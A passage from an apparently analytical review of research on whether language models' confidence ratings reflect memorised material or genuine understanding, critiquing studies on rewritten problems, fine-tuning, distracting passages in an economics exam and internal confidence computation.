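| Field | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
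|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Technology | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Engineering | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Medicine | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| All fields | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o therefore rejected about four in five changed versions of problems it had called feasible. Kale and Nadadur conclude that models take their confidence from memorised solutions. They say the effect is strongest in science and medicine, where standard terms and textbook problems are most common. The scores support this for science, which averages 0.84 across the four models, but medicine averages 0.61, the same as technology, and is Mistral's lowest-scoring field.

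### Other reasons to call a problem infeasible

The study has no baseline for the final prompt, because the models rated the unchanged problems only under the earlier one. The earlier prompt introduces "a simple task" and asks for a single word, so a model can reply "feasible" without doing any work. Under the final prompt, a model that answers "feasible" has to supply a solution in the same reply, while one that answers "infeasible" doesn't have to attempt it. Some models might have rejected many of their own unchanged problems under the final prompt.

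The way the researchers obtained the problems makes this more likely. They first prompt for a problem "just the right side of your feasibility boundary", so many of the problems should be borderline. Suppose a model calls such a problem feasible 60% of the time, whatever the details. The researchers keep only the problems it happens to call feasible. When they ask again with slightly different wording, it calls 40% of those infeasible, which gives a MIRAGE score of 0.40 without any memorisation. Claude's score is only a little higher.

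The changes can also make a problem harder or impossible. The translated instructions refer to data that is still in English, so the model has to match terms across two languages. Altering numbers by a fixed rule can produce invalid values. For example, raising a probability of 0.9 by 15% gives 1.035, so the right reply is "infeasible".

Flawed questions lower a model's confidence. *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and compared models' stated confidence on the faulty and repaired versions. Models were more confident after the repair when the fault was in the problem statement. Familiarity would have made them more confident on the faulty versions, which came out first and which they had more chance to train on.

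Kale and Nadadur checked a tenth of their changed problems by hand. Kale's 2026 conference version of *Mirage of Mastery* adds that experts checked all of them and removed any that had become harder. But the number of problems and every score are the same in both versions, so either the experts did this work before the first version appeared or it made no difference to the results.

It is also unclear whether the models had memorised the original problems. A model asked to write a problem might copy a textbook exercise or compose a new one, and the researchers used settings that discourage repetition. The models also didn't have to solve the originals, so the first rating of "feasible" may have been unfounded. If so, a later rating of "infeasible" is a more accurate measure of the model's abilities, and the fall in confidence has nothing to do with recall.

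A second score in the same study, SKEW, raises doubts about the calculations. Each original problem and its three changed versions form six pairs, and SKEW is the share of those pairs with different verdicts. If the model calls the original feasible and all three changed versions infeasible, three of the six pairs differ, and SKEW is 0.5. Mistral's MIRAGE score of 0.96 in science means that it did this for nearly every problem, so its SKEW must be at least 0.48, but the reported figure is 0.34. Claude's overall SKEW of 0.32 should be the average of its scores in the four fields, but it is lower than all of them. The overall MIRAGE scores match the averages of their fields.

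Rating the 136 unchanged problems under the final prompt would answer the main objection. If Claude rejected 40% of them, the changes would account for only 6 of its 46 percentage points. The researchers would still have to test the new terms, the translation and the new numbers separately to find out which mattered.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) has such a baseline, but for accuracy. Eleven models were given 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. They solved nearly all the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones, often because they repeated the old solution. This is much better evidence of memorisation, because the originals are famous and the models could solve them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the models as repeating old solutions "confidently", but they are referring to how the answers read. If asked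 to rate its confidence, a model might still give a low rating to a wrong solution it had written in an assured tone.

### Familiar physics questions in new settings

The Force Concept Inventory is one of the best-known tests of the kind that physics teachers combine with certainty ratings. It dates from 1992 and has 30 multiple-choice questions about force and motion, none of which needs a calculation. Because it is widely used, a model may well have trained on it.

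This suspicion arose soon after ChatGPT's release. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) gave ChatGPT the inventory, and it answered 18 of the 30 questions correctly, about the level of a student who has just grasped the basic ideas. The study also changed some surface features of the questions to check whether ChatGPT was recognising them, but this made no difference.

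In *WHITHER A.I. TUTORS IN PHYSICS?*, a newer study from the University of Edinburgh, Reid and Galloway also asked ChatGPT for its confidence. They put each question to it ten times. ChatGPT-4o scored 69% on the full inventory and ChatGPT-5.2 scored 86%. Reid and Galloway then chose five questions that need no diagram and wrote a new version of each, testing the same physics in a different setting. For instance, a question about two balls falling from a roof might become one about two suitcases falling from a balcony.

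The study is available as a set of slides, which list scores of 72% and then 46% under the heading "Performance comparison". The text doesn't identify the model or the version of the questions for either score. Most likely, ChatGPT-4o scored 72% on the five original questions and 46% on the new versions. The 72% is close to its 69% on the full test, and a score of 46% for the newer model would hardly fit the slides' conclusion that ChatGPT is "almost flawless on basic introductory physics". With ten answers to each of five questions, the scores would correspond to 36 and 23 correct answers out of 50. However, the two figures could also compare two models, or a model with students.

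Even if that reading is right, a 26-point fall on so few questions is weak evidence. If ChatGPT went from always right to always wrong on one of the five, its score would drop by 20 points. Repeating a question ten times doesn't help much, because the answers to one question tend to agree. The new versions might also be harder, which Reid and Galloway could check by giving both versions to students who had seen neither.

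The slides conclude that ChatGPT "Sometimes reports 99% confidence on 0% correct answers". Presumably this means that it got a question wrong all ten times while reporting near certainty. The sentence doesn't specify whether this happened on original or new versions. If it happened on new versions, confidence stayed high after the familiar details had gone, so a rating would not have warned a student that ChatGPT couldn't answer the question. If it happened on originals, ChatGPT reported near certainty in a wrong answer to a question that was probably in its training data, perhaps because it had learned a common misconception. Neither case shows that familiarity raised its confidence. Showing that would require comparing the ratings for the two versions, preferably for questions that ChatGPT got right in both.

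Newer models can do well on physics questions they have never seen. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 21 questions about relative motion that had not yet appeared online (*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*). GPT-5.2 got 73% right with extended reasoning off and 85% to 86% with it on. First-year physics students got 62%. The scores with reasoning on are close to the 86% that ChatGPT-5.2 scored on the Force Concept Inventory in Edinburgh, although the two tests may differ in difficulty. When the models were wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option repeatedly, mostly because they had misread a drawing. A model can therefore make the same error consistently without having memorised anything about the question.

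### Sentences from before and after training

Instead of rewriting questions, researchers can compare material from a model's training data with similar material that appeared later. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, did this with concluding sentences from medical abstracts. Half the sentences are in The Pile, a public collection of text, and half come from abstracts published too late to be in any of the models' training data. Six of the seven models were trained on The Pile. The seventh, Qwen 7B, was not, so it serves as a control.

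The models classified each sentence by the kind of claim it makes. "The drug lowered blood pressure" states a cause, "the drug may lower blood pressure" hedges it, and "patients on the drug had lower blood pressure" reports only a correlation. A fourth option covers sentences that claim no relationship. The researchers calculated the entropy of the probabilities a model gave the four options, rather than asking it for a rating. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1.39 when it is spread evenly over four. They also had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of every sentence.

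If familiarity raises confidence, entropy should be lower for sentences a model has seen and rise when the wording changes. In the table, each shift is the difference in entropy between two sets of sentences, measured in standard deviations. A negative figure should mean the model was more confident about the original wording, or about the sentences in The Pile.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean entropy | Original vs paraphrase | The Pile vs newer |
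|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 24.8% | 1.34 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 1.32 | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 1.32 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| GPT-J 6B | 17.5% | 1.35 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.8% | 0.29 | 0.02 | −0.15 |

Accuracy was almost the same for seen and newer sentences, differing by less than 1.5 percentage points in the models trained on The Pile. Entropy shifted with rewording in five of the seven models, but not in a consistent direction. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues write that the Pythia models became less certain when the wording changed, but their detailed results don't support this, since one Pythia model shifted in the opposite direction from the other two.

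Three of the models trained on The Pile were clearly more certain about the older sentences, which they had seen, than about the newer ones. But so was Qwen, which had not trained on The Pile, so memorisation may not be the reason. The older sentences may be easier to classify with certainty, or Qwen may have seen the same abstracts elsewhere, which the researchers can't rule out. The differences are also tiny. For Pythia 7B, the difference is 0.31 standard deviations, or about 0.02 on the scale that runs to 1.39.

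The larger problem is that most of these models couldn't do the task. Only Qwen scored noticeably above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that guesses has no answer for familiarity to strengthen, so its probabilities may reflect little more than a bias towards certain options or positions in the list. The preferences of the other six models were nearly unrelated from one paraphrase to the next, with correlations below 0.2, whereas Qwen's exceeded 0.7. Qwen was therefore the only model whose choices clearly depended on the content, and it was also the only one not trained on The Pile.

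Even perfect memorisation of a sentence would not have helped the models much, because a sentence such as "the drug may lower blood pressure" appeared in their training data without a label saying that it hedges a causal claim. There is also little sign that the models had memorised the sentences. When they had to choose between the original sentence and its paraphrases, they picked the original 24.8% of the time, about the rate expected from chance. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reliable memorisation takes more than 100 exact repetitions. Their experiment therefore tests whether having seen a text once or a few times raises confidence, which is a weaker condition than having memorised it.

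The study also compared Pythia 7B with Dolly 7B, which is the same model with further training on following instructions, so both have seen the same sentences. Dolly was no more accurate but was more confident, with an entropy of 0.91 compared with Pythia's 1.32, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36 compared with 0.13. The drop in entropy was about twenty times the difference between seen and newer sentences in Pythia 7B. A researcher who compares confidence across models to detect memorisation could easily be measuring differences in instruction training instead.

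### Longer training on the same solutions

Another approach is to keep the test questions fixed and change how much the model has memorised. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 maths problems with written solutions. They compared the model after three passes through this material with the same model after ten. The ten-pass version is what they call over-memorised, meaning that it has learned the training solutions too closely but still scores well on new questions. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, the two versions were about equally accurate:

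| | Three passes | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Average accuracy after a neutral opening | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less similar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| ECE | 0.145 | 0.204 |

Confidence here is the average token probability over the whole written solution. After ten passes, most solutions had a confidence above 0.9. If the calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, mean confidence would have risen from about 0.90 to about 0.97, while accuracy hardly changed.

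The ten-pass version was more confident, but its answers were also more fragile. The researchers added harmless openings such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together," which is a much milder change than adding a whole irrelevant passage. The ten-pass version's score fell by 4.0 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the three-pass version. By the behavioural definition, the ten-pass version relied more on surface pattern-matching.

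The cause is the way training adjusts probabilities. At each step, the training text contains one particular token, and the model's score for every possible token changes according to its gradient:

gradient = current probability − 1 for the token in the text

gradient = current probability for every other token

Training makes the token in the text more likely and all other tokens less likely, including those that would have been just as good. Suppose a solution could continue with either "so" or "therefore", and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. After the model trains ten times on a solution that uses "so", the probabilities might become 0.95 and 0.05. The model's token probability for "so" is now high, but its answer is no more likely to be correct.

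The same process explains why accuracy can hold steady while another measure gets much worse. Perplexity measures how unexpected a given text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln(token probability))

With more training passes, the model assigned much lower probability to correct solutions worded differently from its own, such as one that used "therefore". In the experiment, perplexity on the test's reference solutions was about four and a half times as high after ten passes as after three, although the model still reached the right answer about as often in its own wording.

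These results cover only one model's token probabilities, and stated ratings might not have risen in the same way. Memorisation is also not the only source of overconfidence, since the models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident even in answers that showed no signs of recall.

Ruan and colleagues show that heavy memorisation makes a model more confident in general, even on questions it wasn't trained on, so high confidence doesn't reveal which answers it memorised.

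### Separating familiarity from difficulty

In the same experiment, Ruan and colleagues also directly compared familiar and unfamiliar material, although they present this as a test of privacy. They took 500 examples from the training set and 500 unseen examples from the same collection, and tried to tell them apart by the probability the model assigned to each text. The AUROC was 0.585 after three passes and 0.722 after ten, which means that after ten passes a randomly chosen training example was more probable than a randomly chosen unseen one 72% of the time.

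This is the cleanest evidence that memorised material raises a model's confidence, because both sets come from the same collection and should be equally difficult on average. The true effect may be larger, because the problems in the collection were generated from a smaller set of originals, so some "unseen" examples probably resemble ones the model had trained on. But the researchers measured the probability the model assigns to a text they supply, not its confidence in its own answer. An AUROC of 0.722 also means that the scores for the two sets overlap a lot.

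Researchers can't choose what a model trained on when they use an existing test, but they can write a matched version of each question. In *THE ILLUSION OF REASONING*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) reword a maths problem and change its numbers to others of about the same size, but keep the solution steps the same. They then make the model answer immediately, without written reasoning, and compare the probability of the correct answer for the two versions. A model that can solve the problem without written reasoning should do well on both versions, while one that has memorised the answer should do well only on the original. Kale and Nadadur also changed terms and numbers, but Lan and colleagues use the same prompt for both versions.

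Lan and colleagues found that the gap between memorised and clean questions grew as they removed more of the reasoning. With full reasoning, the model could work out many of the clean questions too. A confidence rating given after long reasoning may therefore be high for both kinds, so a researcher looking for signs of memorisation should also ask for a rating before the reasoning starts. The paper's "Contamination Confidence" is a score from 0.5 to 1 for how strongly the results indicate that a model has memorised a whole test, not the model's confidence in an answer.

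It also matters whether the change makes the old answer wrong. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the familiar names in documents with invented ones and asked questions about the text. All nine models became less accurate when the replacement changed the answer. When the answer stayed the same, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models showed a reliable loss. A study of confidence could compare the same two kinds of question. If ratings fall equally for both, unfamiliar names may be harder to follow. If they fall only when the old answer has become wrong, the ratings reflect a conflict between the document and the memorised answer.

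Researchers can also look for the source of a rating in the training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) finds the ten training samples most relevant to the question and answer, and the ten most relevant to the request for a rating and the rating itself. It then estimates which group had more influence on the rating. If the first group did, familiarity with the topic may be raising confidence. If the second did, the model may have learned how people usually express confidence, whatever the question.

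The fine-tuning experiment separates familiarity from difficulty better than the other designs that record confidence, because the researchers control what the model memorises. To test stated ratings directly in the same way, a researcher could write 200 new questions, pick 100 at random and train a model on those questions and their answers until it can reproduce the answers. The model would then rate its answers to all 200 questions. The random choice makes the two halves about equally difficult.

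If the researcher compared ratings on all the correct answers, differences in difficulty would affect the result. After training, the model will get even the hard questions right in the half it has memorised, but only the easier ones in the other half. To avoid this, the researcher could compare ratings only on questions the model already answered correctly before the extra training. Including questions the model had not trained on would also show how much of any rise in confidence is general, as it was in Ruan and colleagues' study, and how much is specific to the memorised questions.

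## An economics exam with irrelevant passages added

An evaluator can also add irrelevant text to a question without changing its facts or answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, did this with graduate economics problems and measured accuracy, consistency and self-rated difficulty on the same material. There is strong evidence that the added passages led models to make mistakes, but the evidence that they made models surer of those mistakes, as the title suggests, is not strong.

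### Sixty problems in four versions

The exam has 60 microeconomics problems on subjects such as monopoly, labour supply and bargaining. Each has one correct answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that models can't train on them, which means readers can't see the added passages either. A made-up problem shows how such a passage might work.

A firm is the only seller of a product. It can sell Q units at a price of 100 − 2Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. What price gives the highest profit? Revenue is 100Q − 2Q², so one more unit brings in about 100 − 4Q. The firm should expand until this equals the cost of a unit:

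100 − 4Q = 20, so Q = 20 and the price is 60

Now add a passage: "Last year the firm paid 300 for a licence that it cannot resell. Its accountants spread this over 20 units, at 15 per unit." The best price is still 60, because the firm has spent the 300 whatever it charges now. A solver who adds the 15 to the unit cost gets a different result:

100 − 4Q = 35, so Q = 16.25 and the price is 67.50

The answer follows from correct algebra, but the solver started from the wrong cost. The real problems are longer, with a median of 226 words, and the passage typically adds 37.

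Akimitsu prepared each problem with and without its passage, and presented both versions with and without the request "Provide a complete explanation." Thirty-eight models answered all four versions of each problem five times, each time in a new conversation at temperature zero. This produced 45,600 answers, of which 198 were cut off or failed. Grok 4.3, which was not one of the 38, graded the rest, mostly by comparing them with the worked solutions. On a sample of explained answers, a second grading model gave the same grade 97.6% of the time.

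### The loss of accuracy

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no explanation requested | 55.2% | 0.860 |
| With passage, no explanation requested | 43.6% | 0.867 |
| Original, explanation requested | 62.2% | 0.878 |
| With passage, explanation requested | 49.1% | 0.869 |

Adding an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 18 points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, by as much as 27.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.2 points. On average, the models scored 58.7% on the original problems, so they lost about a fifth of their correct answers. Akimitsu puts the loss at about a quarter because he compares it with a mean accuracy that includes the versions with the passage.

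Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't reduce the loss. In the explained answers, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, while the share whose final answer followed from the reasoning hardly changed (85.9% and 84.6%). Like the price of 67.50, the typical mistake therefore comes with a full and coherent derivation that a reader could easily accept.

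One might expect models that reason at length before answering to notice that a passage is irrelevant. Akimitsu sorted the models by whether they produced separate reasoning before the visible answer.

| Reasoning mode | Models | Original | With passage | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Available but off | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
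| None | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The differences in points lost could be chance (p = 0.67), and Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. But the data can't rule out a fair amount of protection, since models without a reasoning mode might lose up to about nine points more than models that reason by default, or three points fewer. As a share of their correct answers (the last column, calculated from the others), models without a reasoning mode lost nearly a third, while models that reason by default lost a sixth. It isn't obvious whether points or shares are the better measure. Models in the lower two rows can also write out their steps in the visible answer, so the comparison isn't between reasoning and no reasoning.

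Reasoning models did better in *DAGGER* (2026), which added distracting details to maths word problems. They still lost 14 to 20 points, while standard models that worked step by step from examples lost up to 41.

### Whether models repeat the wrong answer

Akimitsu measures consistency over the five runs by counting how often the answer changes:

consistency = (5 − number of changes) / 5

The score is based on how often the answer changes from one run to the next. A model that answers 60, 60, 67.50, 67.50, 67.50 changes once and scores 0.8. With the same five answers in the order 60, 67.50, 60, 67.50, 67.50, it would change three times and score 0.4. The score therefore depends on the order of the answers, unlike the share of answers that agree.

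On average, the passage left consistency almost unchanged. It fell by 0.015 in models that reason by default and rose by about 0.017 in models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu takes this to mean that a model without a reasoning mode keeps giving the same wrong answer, while a reasoning model's answers vary. The difference between the groups is statistically reliable (p = 0.003) but small. Each change of answer lowers consistency by 0.2, so a rise of 0.017 amounts to one fewer change in about every 12 sets of five answers. Only five of the models had no reasoning mode, two from the Gemini 2.0 family and three from Qwen3.

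The score counts right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't directly measure how often models repeat their mistakes. If accuracy falls by 14 points while consistency rises slightly, a model must be repeating more wrong answers, but this is also true of the reasoning models, whose accuracy fell by 11 points while their consistency barely changed. Both groups mostly repeated their answers, whether right or wrong.

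The temperature setting makes the groups harder to compare. At zero, a model should always take its most probable next token, so it can repeat an answer that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1 ignore the setting and keep some randomness, so their answers would vary in the same situation. Althoubi avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off within the same models, and found that reasoning made wrong answers more alike. That experiment had no irrelevant passages, so both results can be true, but it is a reason not to expect inconsistent answers to reveal when a reasoning model is wrong.

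### Ratings of difficulty and the room to fall

In separate conversations, Akimitsu had the models rate the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it. Their ratings of the original problems covered most of the scale but predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of only −0.185. The table divides the pairs of model and problem into four groups by rating.

| Rating of the original | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with passage | Loss in points | Never solved |
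|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

Models could identify the hardest problems, but they did no better on the problems they rated easiest than on the next-easiest group. Adding the irrelevant passage lowered scores most on the problems they rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those they rated hardest.

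Part of this contrast is a floor effect. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so an added passage can't lower a model's accuracy on a problem it never solves. The last column shows how often a model failed all ten attempts at the original problem. Suppose a model never solves four out of ten hard problems and loses 10 points on each of the other six. Its average loss across all ten is only 6 points.

Akimitsu replies that accuracy on the hardest group was 38.1%, well above the floor. But that average can include problems that a model never solves, and accuracy on those cannot fall. Akimitsu acknowledges this and repeats the analysis without the cases a model never solved. For each extra point of rated difficulty, the loss shrinks by 1.8 points in the full data and by 1.4 points without those cases. If only cases that the model solved at least half the time are kept, the loss shrinks by 0.9 points,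 which is no longer statistically reliable.

The first two rows of the table are easier to compare because the models were about equally accurate on both groups, and the groups had about the same share of unsolvable cases. The loss is still larger on the problems rated easiest, but only by 3.3 points. Some of that difference may come from problem length rather than the models' judgement. The problems range from 85 to 392 words, and if shorter ones look easier, a 37-word passage makes up a larger share of the text in the problems rated easiest.

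### Whether the models were more confident

The title's second claim rests on the difficulty ratings. Models rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier on average than the originals, although they got more of the versions with the passage wrong. If the passage had no effect on ratings, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.071). The 95% interval runs from about 0.38 points easier to 0.02 points harder. It includes zero, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain, and Akimitsu says the finding depends on the direction, not the size. The difference is less than a tenth of the ratings' standard deviation of 2.1.

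Even a large and certain difference in difficulty ratings would not show that models were more confident in their wrong answers. A model that rates difficulty without solving the problem has no answer to be confident in. It might rate the monopoly problem 3 out of 10 with or without the licence, then report 95% confidence in its answer of 60 without the licence and 70% in its answer of 67.50 with it, because the licence made it hesitate. The difficulty ratings would not show that drop. A model can also rate a problem 9 and be sure of its answer.

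Another kind of confidence seems to move the other way. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that the entropy of models' output, a measure of uncertainty, rose steadily as researchers added misleading passages to the input. The tasks were different, though, and stated confidence might not follow entropy. To test the title's claim, Akimitsu would have to ask for a confidence rating after every answer and compare the ratings with and without the added passage. He would also have to look separately at the problems that the model got right without the passage and wrong with it.

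*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* includes confidence ratings of this kind from medical residents whom researchers had tried to steer towards particular wrong diagnoses. The residents' average confidence was 63% in correct diagnoses, 54% in the wrong diagnoses they had been steered towards and 47% in other wrong diagnoses. But the steering mostly failed, so there were only 28 errors of the intended kind, and the gap between 54% and 47% could be due to chance.

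### What being misled shows

Akimitsu wants to distinguish correct answers that a model recalls from a familiar pattern from those it works out from the economic mechanism in the problem. The irrelevant passage doesn't change the mechanism, so a model that works from the mechanism should get the same answer with or without it. The behavioural definition of understanding seems to support this, since an answer that changes when someone adds irrelevant text depends on surface details.

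However, the passage can't show whether an answer was memorised, because it leaves the right answer unchanged. A model that has memorised "60" for the monopoly problem will be right with or without the licence, so ignoring the passage is weak evidence of understanding.

Being misled is also ambiguous, because the passage gives the solver the extra task of deciding what matters before applying any economics. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five small models several maths problems at once and asked for the answer to one. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.3% when they shuffled the sentences within each problem, and to 55.1% when they mixed the sentences of different problems together, although the mathematics required stayed the same. Extra material did the most harm when it competed with the information needed for the answer, as the 15 per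 unit competes with the real cost of 20.

Supposedly irrelevant passages sometimes contain information that a sensible reader would use. In 2024, researchers at Apple added a supposedly irrelevant clause to school maths problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took this as a sign of pattern-matching. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with new clauses, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and found a similar drop. But many of the clauses were ambiguous. In one, reviewers had later reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the score. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. With those clauses, accuracy fell by no more than two points for any of the three models tested, which could be chance.

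This objection is serious, but the filter makes it look stronger than it is. If one model keeps only the clauses it classifies as irrelevant, other models will probably classify them the same way. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the losses were still close to zero, which eases this concern a little. People would be better judges. For the economics exam, other economists could request the problems and mark any passage that a careful student might reasonably use.

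They could also sort the passages by whether ignoring them takes knowledge of economics or only attention. To ignore the licence, the solver has to know that money already spent should not affect the price. A passage giving the firm's founding date would only require the solver to notice that the date is irrelevant. Of these two mistakes, only being misled by the licence shows a gap in a model's understanding of costs.

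We can't tell from the overall loss of correct answers how often being misled reflects pattern-matching. Suppose half of a model's correct answers come from understanding and half from pattern-matching, and that adding the irrelevant passage makes it lose 21% of its correct answers, about the average in the exam.

| | Understood answers lost | Matched answers lost | Chance that a lost answer was matched |
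|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 21% | 21% | 50% |
| Case B | 14% | 28% | 67% |
| Case C | 2% | 40% | 95% |

All three cases produce the same overall loss, but being misled is no evidence of pattern-matching in case A and nearly proof of it in case C. To tell which case applies, a researcher needs to know how often an irrelevant passage misleads someone who understands the problem.

### What a human comparison would add

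People who know a subject do get misled. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) compared ChatGPT with medical residents on the same written cases. In one, the patient had stomach cancer, but the researchers added details that suggest an ulcer: he smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer.

| Misleading details | Residents | ChatGPT 4.0 |
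|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 58% |
| At the start of the case | 39% | 25% |
| At the end of the case | 44% | 34% |

ChatGPT lost more than the residents did, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Without the residents' results for comparison, its losses might have looked like proof that it was only matching symptoms to diseases. However, the details do make an ulcer more likely, so a good doctor has to weigh them.

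Among doctors, knowledge does protect against misleading resemblances. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* tested 62 residents on cases that resembled ones they had just seen but had different causes. Residents who knew more about the features that distinguish the diseases were misled by the resemblance in an average of 0.35 out of four cases, compared with 0.97 for those who knew less. Being misled was therefore some evidence of weaker knowledge, as in case B.

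Akimitsu found no such link across models. Accuracy on the original problems had a correlation of 0.00 with the number of points lost. But the same loss in points is a smaller share of a stronger model's correct answers, so by that measure the more capable models may still be better protected. A 12-point loss would be about a seventh of the correct answers for the best model, which got 83.4% of the originals right, and almost half for the weakest, which got 27.4%.

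When nobody had asked for an explanation, models responded about 12% faster with the passage added. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, found a similar pattern in medical students, who spent 11% less time per word when misleading details came early in a case, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the researchers had told the students to work quickly, and the models gave fewer unrequested explanations when the passage was present, which would save time by itself.

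Students can also be more distractible on easy problems than on hard ones. Scheiter, Gerjets and Heise (2014), in *Distraction during learning with hypermedia*, gave students probability problems alongside interesting but irrelevant pages. The pages alone did not lower their performance. When students knew they would need the pages for a later task, they did worse on the easy problems but not on the hard ones, probably because hard problems demand more concentration. The larger losses on the economics problems that models rated easy are therefore not necessarily unique to models.

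None of this shows how economics students would do on Akimitsu's exam, since the effect of irrelevant material on people varies. *Word problems*, a review of research on school maths, reports that extra numbers lower students' accuracy because students believe they should use every number given. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* found no such effect in pupils from grades 3 to 6. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, by Webson, Loo and colleagues, tested a common assumption that irrelevant instructions would make people do badly, and found that people reliably ignored such instructions.

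For comparison, graduate students would need to take the exam, with each student seeing only one version of a problem because they would remember the other. They would rate their confidence in each answer, then solve a second problem that uses the same mechanism in a new setting. If students who solve the second problem still lose a fifth of their correct answers when the passage is added, being misled is weak evidence about understanding. If the passage misleads only those who fail the second problem, it is a good test of understanding in people. The models should take the second problem as well, to check whether the same holds for them. If experienced economists also give the answer the passage suggests, the errors probably come from the passage rather than a lack of understanding.

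## How a model produces its confidence rating and whether it acts on it

A model could produce a rating of 90% in three ways. It could imitate its training text, writing "90%" because numbers like that tend to follow answers like this one. It could read out how easily it generated the answer, which would make the rating roughly a token probability put into words. Or it could evaluate the finished answer separately, in which case it could give a low rating to an answer it had just produced with high probability.

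How a model produces its confidence rating affects whether the rating can help tell understanding from pattern-matching. An imitated rating would depend on the style of the question and reveal little about the answer. A rating read from token probabilities would be high for a memorised string, since memorisation makes its tokens more probable. If the model evaluates its answer, it might catch a pattern-matched one that doesn't fit, such as "drive" in reply to the gift-card version of the car-wash puzzle.

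Models seem to produce their confidence ratings partly by copying the way people express certainty. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* reaches this conclusion by tracing ratings back to training text. It also concludes that larger models are no more likely than smaller ones to base their ratings on content. However, the method finds relevant training text by shared words, so it could miss text that taught the model about the subject in different words.

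### Confidence before the request

The most detailed evidence that models evaluate their answers comes from experiments on a model's internals. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered 77.4% of 7,858 trivia questions correctly. Its confidence ratings, given in ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", were moderately informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

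The researchers showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, then a line break, the rating instructions, and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the later instructions. If those activations already determine part of the rating, the model must have formed some of its confidence before it processed the instructions.

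To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, the technique that Simhi and colleagues used to check for stored knowledge. They took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and used the difference between their average activations as a direction for confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Adding the direction at the line break raised Gemma's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the 62 layers through which Gemma processes each token. Steering at the final colon also worked, but only later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

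In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the answer and then restored one piece of the computation. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average taken from 100 other answers, which brought the rating down to the lowest class. They then put back the original activations at one position in one layer:

recovery = (rating after restoring − rating when damaged) / (original rating − rating when damaged)

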